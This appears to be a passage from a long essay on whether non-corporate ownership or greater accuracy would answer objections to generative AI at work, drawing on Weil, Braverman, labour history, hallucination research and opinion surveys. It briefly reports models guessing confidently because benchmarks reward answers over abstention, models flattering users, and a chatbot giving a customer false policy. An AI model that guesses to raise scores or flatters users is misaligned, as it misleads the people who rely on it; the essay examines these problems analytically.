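The French philosopher Simone Weil raised both of these difficulties in a 1934 essay collected in *Oppression and Liberty*. She thought Marx had described capitalist oppression so well that "one finds it hard to visualize how this mechanism could cease to function".

Part of her argument concerns competition. Marx himself held that capitalists exploit workers mainly to expand faster than their rivals. Weil replied that any working group with rivals must limit what its members consume so it can spend more on the struggle. A socialist country with capitalist enemies has even more reason to drive its workers hard, and she thought Russia had shown this. Ines's cooperative would face a mild version of this pressure. If the streaming company offers subtitles from its own model at a tenth of the price, the members can vote to translate by hand,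 but only while some customers will pay for it.

Weil's deeper argument is that the worker's subordination is "founded on the factory organization and not on the system of property". Modern production rests on specialisation, which for her meant "the enslavement of those who execute to those who co-ordinate". Managers understand how the pieces fit together, while workers carry out instructions whose reasons they can't see. She saw the same division in the state, in science and in the workers' own parties. Abolishing private property would therefore be "far from sufficient" to stop work in mines and factories from weighing on people as servitude.

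Weil judged work by how much people think while doing it. She found a fisherman in a small boat more enviable than a worker on a production line, even though he is colder, poorer and in more danger, because he has to use his own judgement to deal with the wind and waves. She admired a group of builders who run into a problem, each think it over, and then adopt the best suggestion, whether or not it came from the foreman. In her ideal society, every worker would understand the methods of the other trades, and the trades would be coordinated simply enough for anyone to check. She called this "purely utopian" and used it as a standard for judging real workplaces.

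By that standard, greater accuracy could make Ines's job worse. She has to work out why a joke fails when she corrects a bad subtitle, and she would lose that thinking if she only had to approve perfect ones. Voting at the cooperative's monthly meeting would give her some control over the group, which Weil also valued, but it wouldn't make her work on other days require more thought.

Weil claims too much when she blames specialisation itself. A translator who knows nothing about video compression depends on an engineer, but the engineer doesn't enslave her. Weil's complaint is much stronger against a division within one trade, where some people make the decisions and others apply them. She also thinks property matters, and points out that an artisan with his own tools is more independent than a factory worker, who can do nothing once the boss stops the machine.

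Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a socialist publisher, traced how managers created this division within trades. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) focused on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Taylor urged managers to collect skilled workers' unwritten knowledge, plan each task in an office, and give the workers written instructions with a set time. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It also cut wages, because an employer who divides a skilled job into simple parts can pay less for most of them. He thought the Soviet Union had copied these methods from capitalism, so he didn't think machinery required them. His critics replied that he underrated workers' resistance, and that many employers find it profitable to leave skilled people some discretion.

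Generative AI can reverse Braverman's division. Someone who asks a model for a short story supplies the conception and leaves the execution to the machine, so they look more like Taylor's manager than Taylor's worker. Weil gives a reason to doubt that this is a promotion. She held that planning without doing was also defective, because thought "is exercised in a vacuum" when it never takes hold of an object. Ines's job after the streaming company rehired her fits Braverman's account much better, since the model made the main choices and she tidied up its output.

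### State property and the great workbench

In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), an encyclical, or papal letter on Catholic teaching, John Paul II argues that turning the means of production into state property is "by no means equivalent to 'socializing' that property". Control passes from private owners to another group, which holds it through political power rather than ownership. That group may manage the means of production well, or it may claim a monopoly over them and trample on basic rights. He also rejects the "rigid" capitalism that treats private ownership of the means of production as untouchable. John Paul II had worked in a quarry and a chemical plant in occupied Poland and later served as an archbishop under a communist government. He issued the encyclical while Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, was challenging that government.

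John Paul II holds that property becomes social only when each worker can regard himself as "a part-owner of the great workbench" that everyone shares. He suggests joint ownership, a share in management or profits, and a wide range of bodies with real independence from the state. He argues that people want not only to be paid but also to know that they are working for themselves, even on something owned in common. Too much central control destroys that awareness and makes the worker feel like "just a cog in a huge machine moved from above".

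This position is more hopeful than Weil's, because the right kind of ownership could satisfy it. Ines's cooperative comes close, with a small membership, shared fees and a vote. But John Paul II wants workers to have both a stake in the workbench and a share of the responsibility and creativity at it. A member who owns a fortieth of the model and spends her days approving its output has a stake but does no creative work.

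In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) shifts the focus from ownership to design. He doesn't regard technology as "inherently evil", but he denies that it is ever neutral, because it comes to resemble the people who invent it, pay for it, regulate it and use it. Buying out a company would replace the people who finance a model, but the choices of the people who devised it would remain, at least until somebody retrained it. Catholic Stand's commentary on the encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, quotes Leo's statement that "every technical tool embodies choices and priorities" in what it measures, ignores and optimises. It also relays his call to "disarm" AI, which means freeing it from monopolistic control and from the race to build ever-larger models.

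In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo discusses work in a chapter that also covers truth and freedom. The Catholic Stand commentator thinks the encyclical's promise "thins" here because its account of labour is too slight for its diagnosis. *Laborem Exercens* is still the fuller Catholic treatment of what people need from a job, but *Magnifica Humanitas* adds a reason to look at who designed the tools.

### When the owner changed and the work did not

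Lenin came close to testing Marx's view. Before the revolution he attacked Taylor's system, including in a 1914 article called "The Taylor System: Man's Enslavement by the Machine". Even there he thought that workers would be able to use its methods once they had taken power. In the spring of 1918, with Russian industry collapsing, he urged the Soviet government to study and teach Taylorism and adapt it to socialist ends. He also called for piece-rates and strict obedience to managers during working hours. He expected higher output to shorten the working day and give workers time to help run the state. A group of left-wing Bolsheviks objected that workers who obeyed orders all day would not learn to govern. Soviet factories went on to use time studies and piece-rates on a large scale.

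In the early 1970s the Hungarian poet Miklós Haraszti worked under such methods as a milling machine operator at the Red Star tractor factory in Budapest, which officially belonged to the working class. His book about it was called *Piece-Rates* in Hungarian and was published in English as *A Worker in a Worker's State* (1977). Rate-fixers set a time and a price for every operation. Haraszti found that nobody could earn a living wage by following the technical instructions, so he and the others ran their machines too fast, skipped safety steps and tended two machines at once. The men called all their superiors "them". The authorities tried Haraszti for the manuscript, and he received a suspended prison sentence.

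Haraszti's book describes "homers", small objects such as key rings and ashtrays that workers secretly made for themselves from scrap on the factory's machines. Workers risked punishment and gave up piece-rate earnings to make them. Haraszti says homers appealed to workers because they chose, planned and made them from start to finish. The machine and its legal owner were the same as during their assigned work. The homers support Weil's diagnosis. They also lend some support to Marx, since they show that a milling machine doesn't itself make work miserable.

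Both cases show that state ownership can leave daily work almost unchanged, but not that ownership by the workers would do the same. The Soviet and Hungarian governments banned independent unions, so Marx's defenders can fairly reply that the workers never owned the factories in any sense that mattered. Haraszti was also a newcomer on a bad pay scheme. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who later worked in Hungarian factories, found experienced men who had much more control over their jobs.

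The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country are a better test, because their members do own the firms and elect the people who oversee them. For *The Myth of Mondragón* (1996), the anthropologist Sharryn Kasmir compared one of their appliance factories with a private one nearby. Both had assembly lines, and she found that manual workers in the cooperative had little sense of taking part in its management. Legally owning the firm did not make the line feel much different to them. Members did have far greater job security, and one pair of factories can't settle the question. But of these cases, it is the closest to Ines's situation, and it suggests that she should read the cooperative's work rota as carefully as its articles of association.

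### When workers designed the tool

A new owner can leave the work unchanged, so the people who design the machinery may matter more. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that American managers had a real choice about how to automate machine tools after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing into coded instructions, and the machinist loaded the tape. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, and industry largely abandoned record-playback. Noble concluded that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took planning away from the shop floor, even where record-playback would have been cheaper.

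The choice also had a technical reason. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and a recording can be no better than the machinist's own movements. So the case shows that managers' wish for control influenced the design, but not that the rejected machine would have done every job as well. Later evidence supports Noble in another way. Once machine tools had their own computers, Arndt Sorge and his colleagues compared British and West German factories that used them. They found that German firms more often let the operators write the programs, even though the factories in both countries were privately owned and had similar machines.

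In Britain, employees of Lucas Aerospace tried to change what their company made. The firm was cutting jobs, and about half of its business was military. Its shop stewards asked the workforce what else people with their skills could produce, and in January 1976 they published a plan with about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a bus that could run on both road and rail. Some of the proposals concerned the work itself. Mike Cooley, an engineer who helped lead the effort, argued for remote-controlled devices that would extend a skilled worker's movements instead of robots that would replace the worker. Management rejected the plan, and Lucas later dismissed Cooley. The Lucas Plan shows that workers could propose different technology, but because the company rejected it, no one found out what working with that technology would have been like.

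The Scandinavian UTOPIA project got further. In the early 1980s, newspapers were computerizing typesetting and page make-up, which threatened the typographers' trade. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with researchers in Sweden and Denmark to specify a system that typographers would want to use. Few typographers could judge a written specification, so the team built mock-ups from plywood, paper and slide projectors. Typographers laid out pages on them, and the team changed the design when something got in the way. A Swedish manufacturer used the results in a real system, which the newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out.

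| Case | Who owned | Who designed | What changed in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Taylorism, from 1918 | The state | Managers and engineers, using American methods | Timed tasks and piece-rates spread under the new owner |
| Red Star factory, early 1970s | The state | Engineers and rate-fixers | Little; workers raced the machines to earn a living wage |
| Numerical control, from the 1950s | Mostly private firms | University engineers with Air Force money | Planning moved from the machinist to an office |
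| Lucas Plan, 1976 | A private company | Employees proposed products and tools | Almost nothing, because management refused |
| UTOPIA, early 1980s | Newspaper companies | Typographers and researchers | In a trial, typographers kept the skilled part of page make-up |

UTOPIA is more complicated than its row suggests. The Swedish state owned the manufacturer and the trade union confederation owned *Aftonbladet*, so the project doesn't show how ordinary private owners would have received it. Journalists had no comparable part in the design, though the system affected their work too. The typographers had designed a good tool for their trade, but they couldn't control whether newspapers would keep needing that trade, and desktop publishing soon let people with no typographical training lay out pages on a cheap computer.

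These cases are a limited guide to what will happen with generative AI, mainly because the machines in them still needed workers. Somebody had to set up a milling machine, so designers could argue about how much to leave to that person. If a model could translate a whole film without errors, no translator would be needed, and a cooperative that kept its members translating would be doing so by choice. The cases are also famous because critics of management wrote them up, and nobody has collected the less dramatic ones, in which an owner changed and the work improved a little. Together, the famous cases do show that state ownership is not enough, and that ownership and design can change separately. None of them combines a worker-owned firm with tools that its members designed, which a defender of the cooperative would most want to see tested.

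### Morozov and Benanav on choices inside the models

A recent exchange among left-wing writers applied the question to AI. It began with the economic historian Aaron Benanav's proposal for a socialist economy that would pursue several goals at once, such as sustainability, good work and free time. Firms would still compete, but they could not keep their profits to invest. Elected Investment Boards of workers, consumers and experts would decide which large projects to fund, with the help of a public statistical system that Benanav calls the Data Matrix.

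In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the critic Evgeny Morozov argues that this plan repeats an old socialist error by treating technology as neutral equipment that better institutions can simply take over. He argues that a language model carries the choices of the firm that made it. The firm scraped the text because it was cheap, tuned the model to sound plausible, and charged by use. Even the chat window was a product decision, and it encourages people to treat the model as a companion rather than a library. Morozov draws partly on Feenberg, who disagreed with Borgmann about whether users can redirect a technology.

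Morozov also argues that Benanav's boards would judge AI by people's values, but those values are changing as people use it. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of everyday life, and users and product teams are already settling what a chatbot means for authorship, teaching and intimacy. An assembly therefore could not decide on its values beforehand and then apply them. If a board required a model to be fair, protect privacy and use little energy, Morozov suggests, the result might meet every criterion and still feel "like it was designed over our heads". He would prefer many municipal and cooperative experiments, such as a city model trained on public documents under rules that residents set, or artists' models for endangered languages.

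His claim about built-in choices is right, but some of them are much easier to undo than others. A new owner can replace the chat window and change the pricing within a week. The training data and the behavior a model learned from it are harder to remove, and the new owner may not know what they are. His claim about values proves less than he wants it to, because if using AI changes people's values, it also changes those of the residents who write the rules for the city's model.

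Benanav makes a similar point in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. Having a child or moving to another country also changes what people value, and they still have to make decisions. He thinks Morozov has ignored scarcity. A school could try out existing AI tools from its ordinary budget without asking anybody. But if a district wanted its own system, with hardware and staff, at a cost of 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points that the education sector can invest that year, other schools would go without something. Someone has to choose. Investors and executives do so today, but Benanav wants rival factions to argue over the choice in public on elected boards. The factions wouldn't need to agree on their values in advance, since they would be choosing between concrete projects and could revise their views afterwards.

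He also used the argument from scarcity against AI itself. Money and electricity that go to AI can't go to the green transition, which he considers the more promising revolution because solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper. He supported this ranking with the claim that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks, "remain undelivered". That is no longer true, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He therefore needs a better argument for his ranking, but not for democratic investment, because working agents will attract more money and use more power than agents that don't work.

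Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thought both men had missed something. In *Automate the C-Suite* he argues that AI grew out of the same mid-century mathematics of optimisation as modern economics, and that it embodies capitalism's way of making decisions. It follows, he argues, that AI should replace executives, whose job is to make decisions. His example is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine. The model ordered a live fish and gave away a PlayStation. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive and reported that results improved, possibly in spite of that agent.

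Weatherby doesn't recommend abolishing executives or expect it to happen, and a vending machine is weak evidence for a theory of management. Replacing a chief executive would also leave the shareholders in place. But his thought experiment shows how the split that worried Weil could survive the removal of every boss. He imagines passing the managers' pay to a workforce "subject only to the optimal points discovered by the algorithm". Those workers would have more money and no bosses, but they would still carry out a plan they had not made. Weil wanted coordination that every worker could follow and check. Workers might find it harder to question a plan from a very good model than one from a manager, because the model would usually be right.

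In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that Benanav defended his boards against a charge nobody had made, that they would slow innovation. "The point is about alienation", he writes, meaning what people feel when values reach them ready-made from distant committees. He argues that the longer the chain between those who form a value and those who live with it, the less it means to them. He says that Benanav wanted a blueprint and got "a mood board", and accepts that he has no blueprint to offer.

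This brings the exchange back to Marx, though Morozov stretches the term "alienation." Marx's alienated worker spends the day on an activity that belongs to someone else, whereas Morozov's user dislikes how a product turned out. People are content with many rules set by distant committees, such as the standards for electrical plugs. The complaint is stronger when a committee decides how someone spends the working day. Benanav has the stronger argument about money, because a city that wants to train a large model needs far more computing power than it can get through goodwill.

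Morozov also describes people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build something they have thought of. They work under real constraints, and he thinks they experience the work as free and creative, even though a company owns the model. This is awkward for the view that AI is bound to dehumanise work. These people resemble Haraszti's workmates making homers, except that the machine does much more of the making. If Morozov is right about their experience, corporate ownership isn't always what makes work with AI feel alien, just as state ownership didn't make the milling machines feel like the workers' own. It may matter more whether people can choose their tasks, which most employees can't.

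### Three things "non-corporate" can mean

The historical cases and the exchange about AI do not separate three kinds of control that a company now usually holds. The first is the right to the profits. A state, a charity or a group of workers with that right can spend the profits on wages, shorter hours or cheaper subtitles. This answers much of the objection about lost income but does little for people who dislike what the work has become. Marx made this argument about higher pay, and the same was true at the Budapest factory.

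Another is the power to decide which tasks to automate, if any. Benanav's boards would hold some of this power, and the Lucas stewards wanted a share of it. It is most relevant to the objection that machines replace what people ought to do themselves, because whoever holds it can keep people doing the activity. Legal owners usually have this power on paper, but a manager may exercise it for the members of a large cooperative, and competitors may leave a small cooperative little choice.

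The remaining kind is control over the tool's design, meaning what it does by default, how much it leaves to the user and what its makers trained it on. UTOPIA's typographers had this control without owning the newspapers. Most groups that run a company's open-weight model have only part of it. They can change the interface and adjust the model's behaviour, but not what its makers originally trained it on.

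A group can hold any one of these kinds of control without the others. A government could tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds while leaving every decision about work to employers. A union might win a veto over automation at a firm that still buys its software from a large AI company. So a critic who would drop an objection if AI were "non-corporate" should say which kind of control would have to change hands. For the objection about dehumanised work, the evidence suggests that control over which tasks are automated and how the tool is designed matters more than control over the gains.

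Ines's cooperative could have all three. Its members would share the fees, vote on which films the model translates, and build it to offer suggestions only when a translator asks. They could also freely vote to let it translate everything, because most of them would like the money and the time. Ines would then have no subtitles left to write, even though she had helped design the tool, voted, and received her share.

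## Whether fewer errors have meant less opposition

Ines's viewers stopped complaining once the model that replaced her stopped making mistakes. If most opposition to generative AI were like theirs, it should have weakened as real models became more reliable. Researchers have measured both hallucination and public opinion, but the two sets of measurements are hard to compare.

### Why models guess

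In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text that resembles a very large collection of writing. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, but other people's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and a model can't work them out from a pattern. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

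Developers then adjust the model and judge the result largely by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining.

They propose giving the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. In general, a model with probability *p* of being right would average (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is above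 zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

On this account, much hallucination persists because of what developers reward. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, thinks some of it is unavoidable, because a generative model has to go beyond its training data and no data set can settle which of so many possible outputs are real. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, for instance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and otherwise said it didn't know. Both claims can be true, because that system couldn't write an essay. Abstaining works well for a question about a birthday but is less useful when someone has asked for two thousand words.

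### How to read a hallucination rate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models can't search the web and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

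The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer or got partly right. The rate can therefore be much higher than the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and none partly right, a rate of 59% means that it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declined to answer about 16. About 29% of its 84 answers were wrong.

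The autumn 2026 rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test without the questions that had become too easy, and from the firm's reports on particular models, such as *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column shows what each model's rate would mean if the model got 60 questions out of 100 right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions if 60 are right |
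|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | About 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | About 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | About 2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon but also misinforms its users more often. Carbon leads on the firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with 54 to Opus's 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong.

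A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. A model that declined every question would score zero. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In another test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave as many good answers as Gemma-2-9B, but it abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with Gemma's 59%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

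Even so, models have improved a great deal. In late 2025 Google's best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. It was also the most accurate model at the time, by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its hallucination rate and accuracy together imply about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 5 per 100 on a harder set of questions. Test-makers have also begun to change what they reward, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. A low hallucination rate now counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis's main index of model quality, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, though accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%.

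Few people ask chatbots expert questions with web search turned off, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary user meets an error. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants on the news, which is closer to ordinary use. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases evaluated, according to Voronoi, though newer models may well do better.

### Public opinion as models improved

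The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good.

| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% |

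Pew's figure jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. During those months ChatGPT became famous and OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 40% higher than its predecessor on the company's own tests of factual accuracy. Concern therefore rose while errors fell, and concern has barely changed since. Gallup's figure better supports the idea that better models reduce opposition, but its entire drop came in a single year.

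The two questions measure different things, since someone who thinks AI does as much good as harm may still be more concerned than excited. Better models might raise Pew's figure, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to worry about a model that does the work well.

People may also see as many errors as before because they give better models harder work. In Stack Overflow's surveys of software developers, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, although the tools had improved and more developers were using them. Developers' most common frustration was with answers that were almost right, which can take longer to fix than obvious failures.

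People's reasons are more informative than the trend. In 2025 Pew found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and asked them why. The most common answer, given by about a quarter of them, was that AI weakens human skills and connections. Fewer than a fifth mentioned the difficulty of getting accurate information. Greater accuracy would satisfy only some of this second group, because part of their worry is about deliberate fakes, which better models make more convincing.

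Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans more detailed questions in August 2025. When participants explained their opinion of what generative AI can do, 15% mentioned hallucination. The researchers also asked some participants what could go wrong in a given situation, such as asking a chatbot for a nut-free recipe. Hallucination came up in 27% of those answers and other kinds of poor output in 28%.

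Errors were less prominent when participants explained their opinion of AI's impact, where the main complaints were lost jobs (13%), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). Participants also thought better of AI's capabilities than of its impact, as we would expect if some critics accept that it works well and object to it anyway. But the sample is poorly suited to that comparison, because 93% of participants used generative AI and most were positive about both. Non-users were mostly negative about both and were more likely to object to how companies had collected the training data.

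None of the main results counts people who simply prefer things made by a person, and questions about what could "go wrong" would have missed many of them. Someone who thinks a condolence letter should come from a friend may object to a machine-written one even if nothing goes wrong. Pew came closer to measuring this preference in 2025, when 76% of Americans told it that being able to tell whether a picture, video or text was made by AI or a person was extremely or very important. But people might want to know this to avoid being fooled, so the figure is only an upper limit on the preference for human work.

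These trends can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because too much else changed. About a third of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, twice the share in 2023. If using AI makes people like it, that growth should have lowered concern, while news of job losses and lawsuits should have raised it. Greater accuracy could have reassured many people without changing the overall level of concern. Surveys that ended in 2025 also can't show the effect of the improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon. Still, the trends are evidence against the view that opposition simply falls as errors do. Surveys that ask people to imagine AI that outperforms humans test more directly how much accuracy matters to them.

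### Indifference to truth

Some objections about truth don't depend on how many errors a model makes. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit because the program is designed to produce convincing text, so on their view it would be bullshit even if it were always true. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests an occasional lapse, when the same process produces both true and false sentences.

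"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech made without concern for the truth, and hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper confidently classes ChatGPT's output as soft bullshit. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, or at least carry out its designers' intention that it should seem to care about truth.

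One reply is that indifference to truth doesn't matter in a reliable instrument. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, but we can learn the temperature from it because its reading depends on the temperature. Rathkopf defends a similar view of AI in science. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. Rathkopf argues that scientists can still gain knowledge from it, because they use what they already know about proteins to filter or qualify its output. The whole procedure has to be reliable, even if the model isn't. This works only in fields where people already know enough to build the filter, and a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness doesn't.

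One can also dispute the claim that models are indifferent to truth. Training under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward a model for answering when it is likely to be right and abstaining when it isn't. Earlier research they cite found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct. A model that used those signals to decide when to abstain would behave differently depending on its chance of being right, which is much of what we want from a speaker who cares about truth. If that is enough, the objection is to how models are trained, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% suggests developers can answer a good part of it. Hicks and his colleagues could insist that real concern for truth requires a mind. Their objection would then apply to any mindless machine, including the thermometer, and they would have to explain what makes sentences different.

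The best explanation may be that people treat sentences as testimony and take more from them than the facts they state. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists ways a model can mislead without getting a checkable fact wrong, such as flattering the user or presenting one side of a dispute as the consensus. AA-Omniscience can't detect either, because each of its questions has one short correct answer, so a model could score 100 on it and still flatter every user.

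### Who answers for a machine's statement

When a pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, the customer relies partly on the pharmacist's willingness to take responsibility for that advice. The customer can ask for reasons, complain to a regulator or sue. A chatbot may give more accurate advice, but it has no professional licence that a regulator could take away.

Courts have begun to decide who is liable for chatbots' errors. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a reduced fare after the trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist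 that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

These cases suggest that the objection is partly about law. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service may have to honour what the chatbot tells people, whereas the maker of a general chatbot has been able to rely on a warning. Legislators could change that, and greater accuracy might too, since a company that advertises a nearly perfect model will find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed its output. Non-corporate ownership could make things worse for someone who is harmed, because a volunteer group that releases an open-weight model may have no money to pay damages and no way to recall the copies.

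The public seems to want governments, regulators and AI companies to deal with the harms of generative AI. In the survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 49% of participants gave this responsibility to governments or regulators, 47% to AI companies, and only 12% to users.

Liability rules give Moffatt his money back, but they don't ensure that anyone understood the claim and vouched for it. A newspaper can do this by having an editor approve each machine-written article. The editor has to check the article properly, or the approval only shows whom to blame. Citations help because they lead readers to people who answer for what they wrote. But a model can cite the wrong source or invent one, so someone still has to check the sources.

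### Errors too rare to look for

As models improve, automation bias makes people less likely to open the link. Li, Yi and Chen call this part of an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to reduce errors can create other harms. In an experiment that supports the idea, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help with assessing job applications. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a somewhat worse one.

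But the paradox has a limit, because a more accurate model can leave people better off even if they stop checking it. Suppose a model's errors fall from 20 per hundred answers to 2, and people stop checking altogether. The 2 errors that get through leave them worse off only if they used to catch more than 18 of the 20, and few people check a chatbot that carefully. Professionals who do, such as pharmacists and proofreaders, could be worse off. Errors also differ in severity. If the remaining ones are mostly in unusual cases, such as rare drug interactions, they may do more harm than the many that were eliminated.

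Better design can reduce this problem by showing people where to look. Suppose a model subtitles a film of 1,200 lines and gets two wrong. Ines would have to check all 1,200, and her attention would probably drift after a few hundred correct ones. If the model marked the 30 lines it was least sure of, and both mistakes were among them, she could find them in a few minutes. But she would miss any mistake the model was confident about, and marking the doubtful lines may make readers trust the others even more.

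## Surveys that ask people to imagine better AI

Because opinion trends can't isolate the effect of accuracy, some researchers ask people about AI as it is, then ask again after telling them to imagine AI that does the same job better than a person. People who object only the first time were objecting at least partly to the AI's performance. Those who object both times may have an objection that better performance wouldn't remove, or they may doubt that AI could perform that well.

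### Better and cheaper AI in 940 occupations

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School used this method in their working paper "Performance or Principle" (October 2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, and each participant read the official descriptions of ten chosen at random. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

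*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) sets out the questions. Participants first said whether AI with its current capabilities should assist workers with the core tasks of the job, which Friis and Riley call augmentation, or take over those tasks completely, which they call automation. Participants then answered again after imagining AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

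*Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports that a majority supported automation in 30% of the occupations with current AI and in 58% with the imagined AI. Support for augmentation was already about 94% and rose only slightly. So people are much more willing to accept AI that helps workers than AI that replaces them, even when the replacement does better work.

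Allwork.Space takes the jump from 30% to 58% as a sign that confidence in performance matters more than ethics. Both figures are shares of occupations, not of jobs or people, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. About 25 people rated each occupation. If 12 of them support automating it now and 13 support automating it in the imagined future, one person's change of mind is enough to add it to the 58%. The share of people in favour may therefore have risen by much less than the share of occupations.

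The imagined AI is both better and cheaper, so we can't tell which difference persuaded people. For someone worried about wages, a much lower price is a reason to say no, because it gives employers a stronger motive to replace staff.

That may help to explain the 42% of occupations in which most people didn't support automation even if AI were better and cheaper. Friis and Riley classify only about 12% of occupations as off limits on principle. In the remaining 30% or so, most people didn't clearly regard automation as wrong in itself. If they accepted the scenario, poor performance can't be the reason they withheld support. They may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, or of who would keep the savings, and a different owner could address both.

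### What puts an occupation off limits

Economists and sociologists use "repugnance" for objections to trades such as the sale of organs, which most countries forbid even when buyers and sellers are willing. Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale to measure moral repugnance towards AI, the judgement that using it for something is wrong regardless of its benefits. One item reads "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another is about feeling betrayed on learning that someone had used AI in the job. A participant's repugnance score for an occupation is the average of their seven answers and ranges from 1 to 7.

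Friis and Riley then averaged these scores for each occupation and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in who rated it. They classed AI as repugnant in an occupation if the whole range was above 4, the neutral midpoint, and as permissible if it was all below 4. If the range included 4, they classed the occupation as ambivalent. They classed AI as repugnant in about 12% of the occupations, or some 110.

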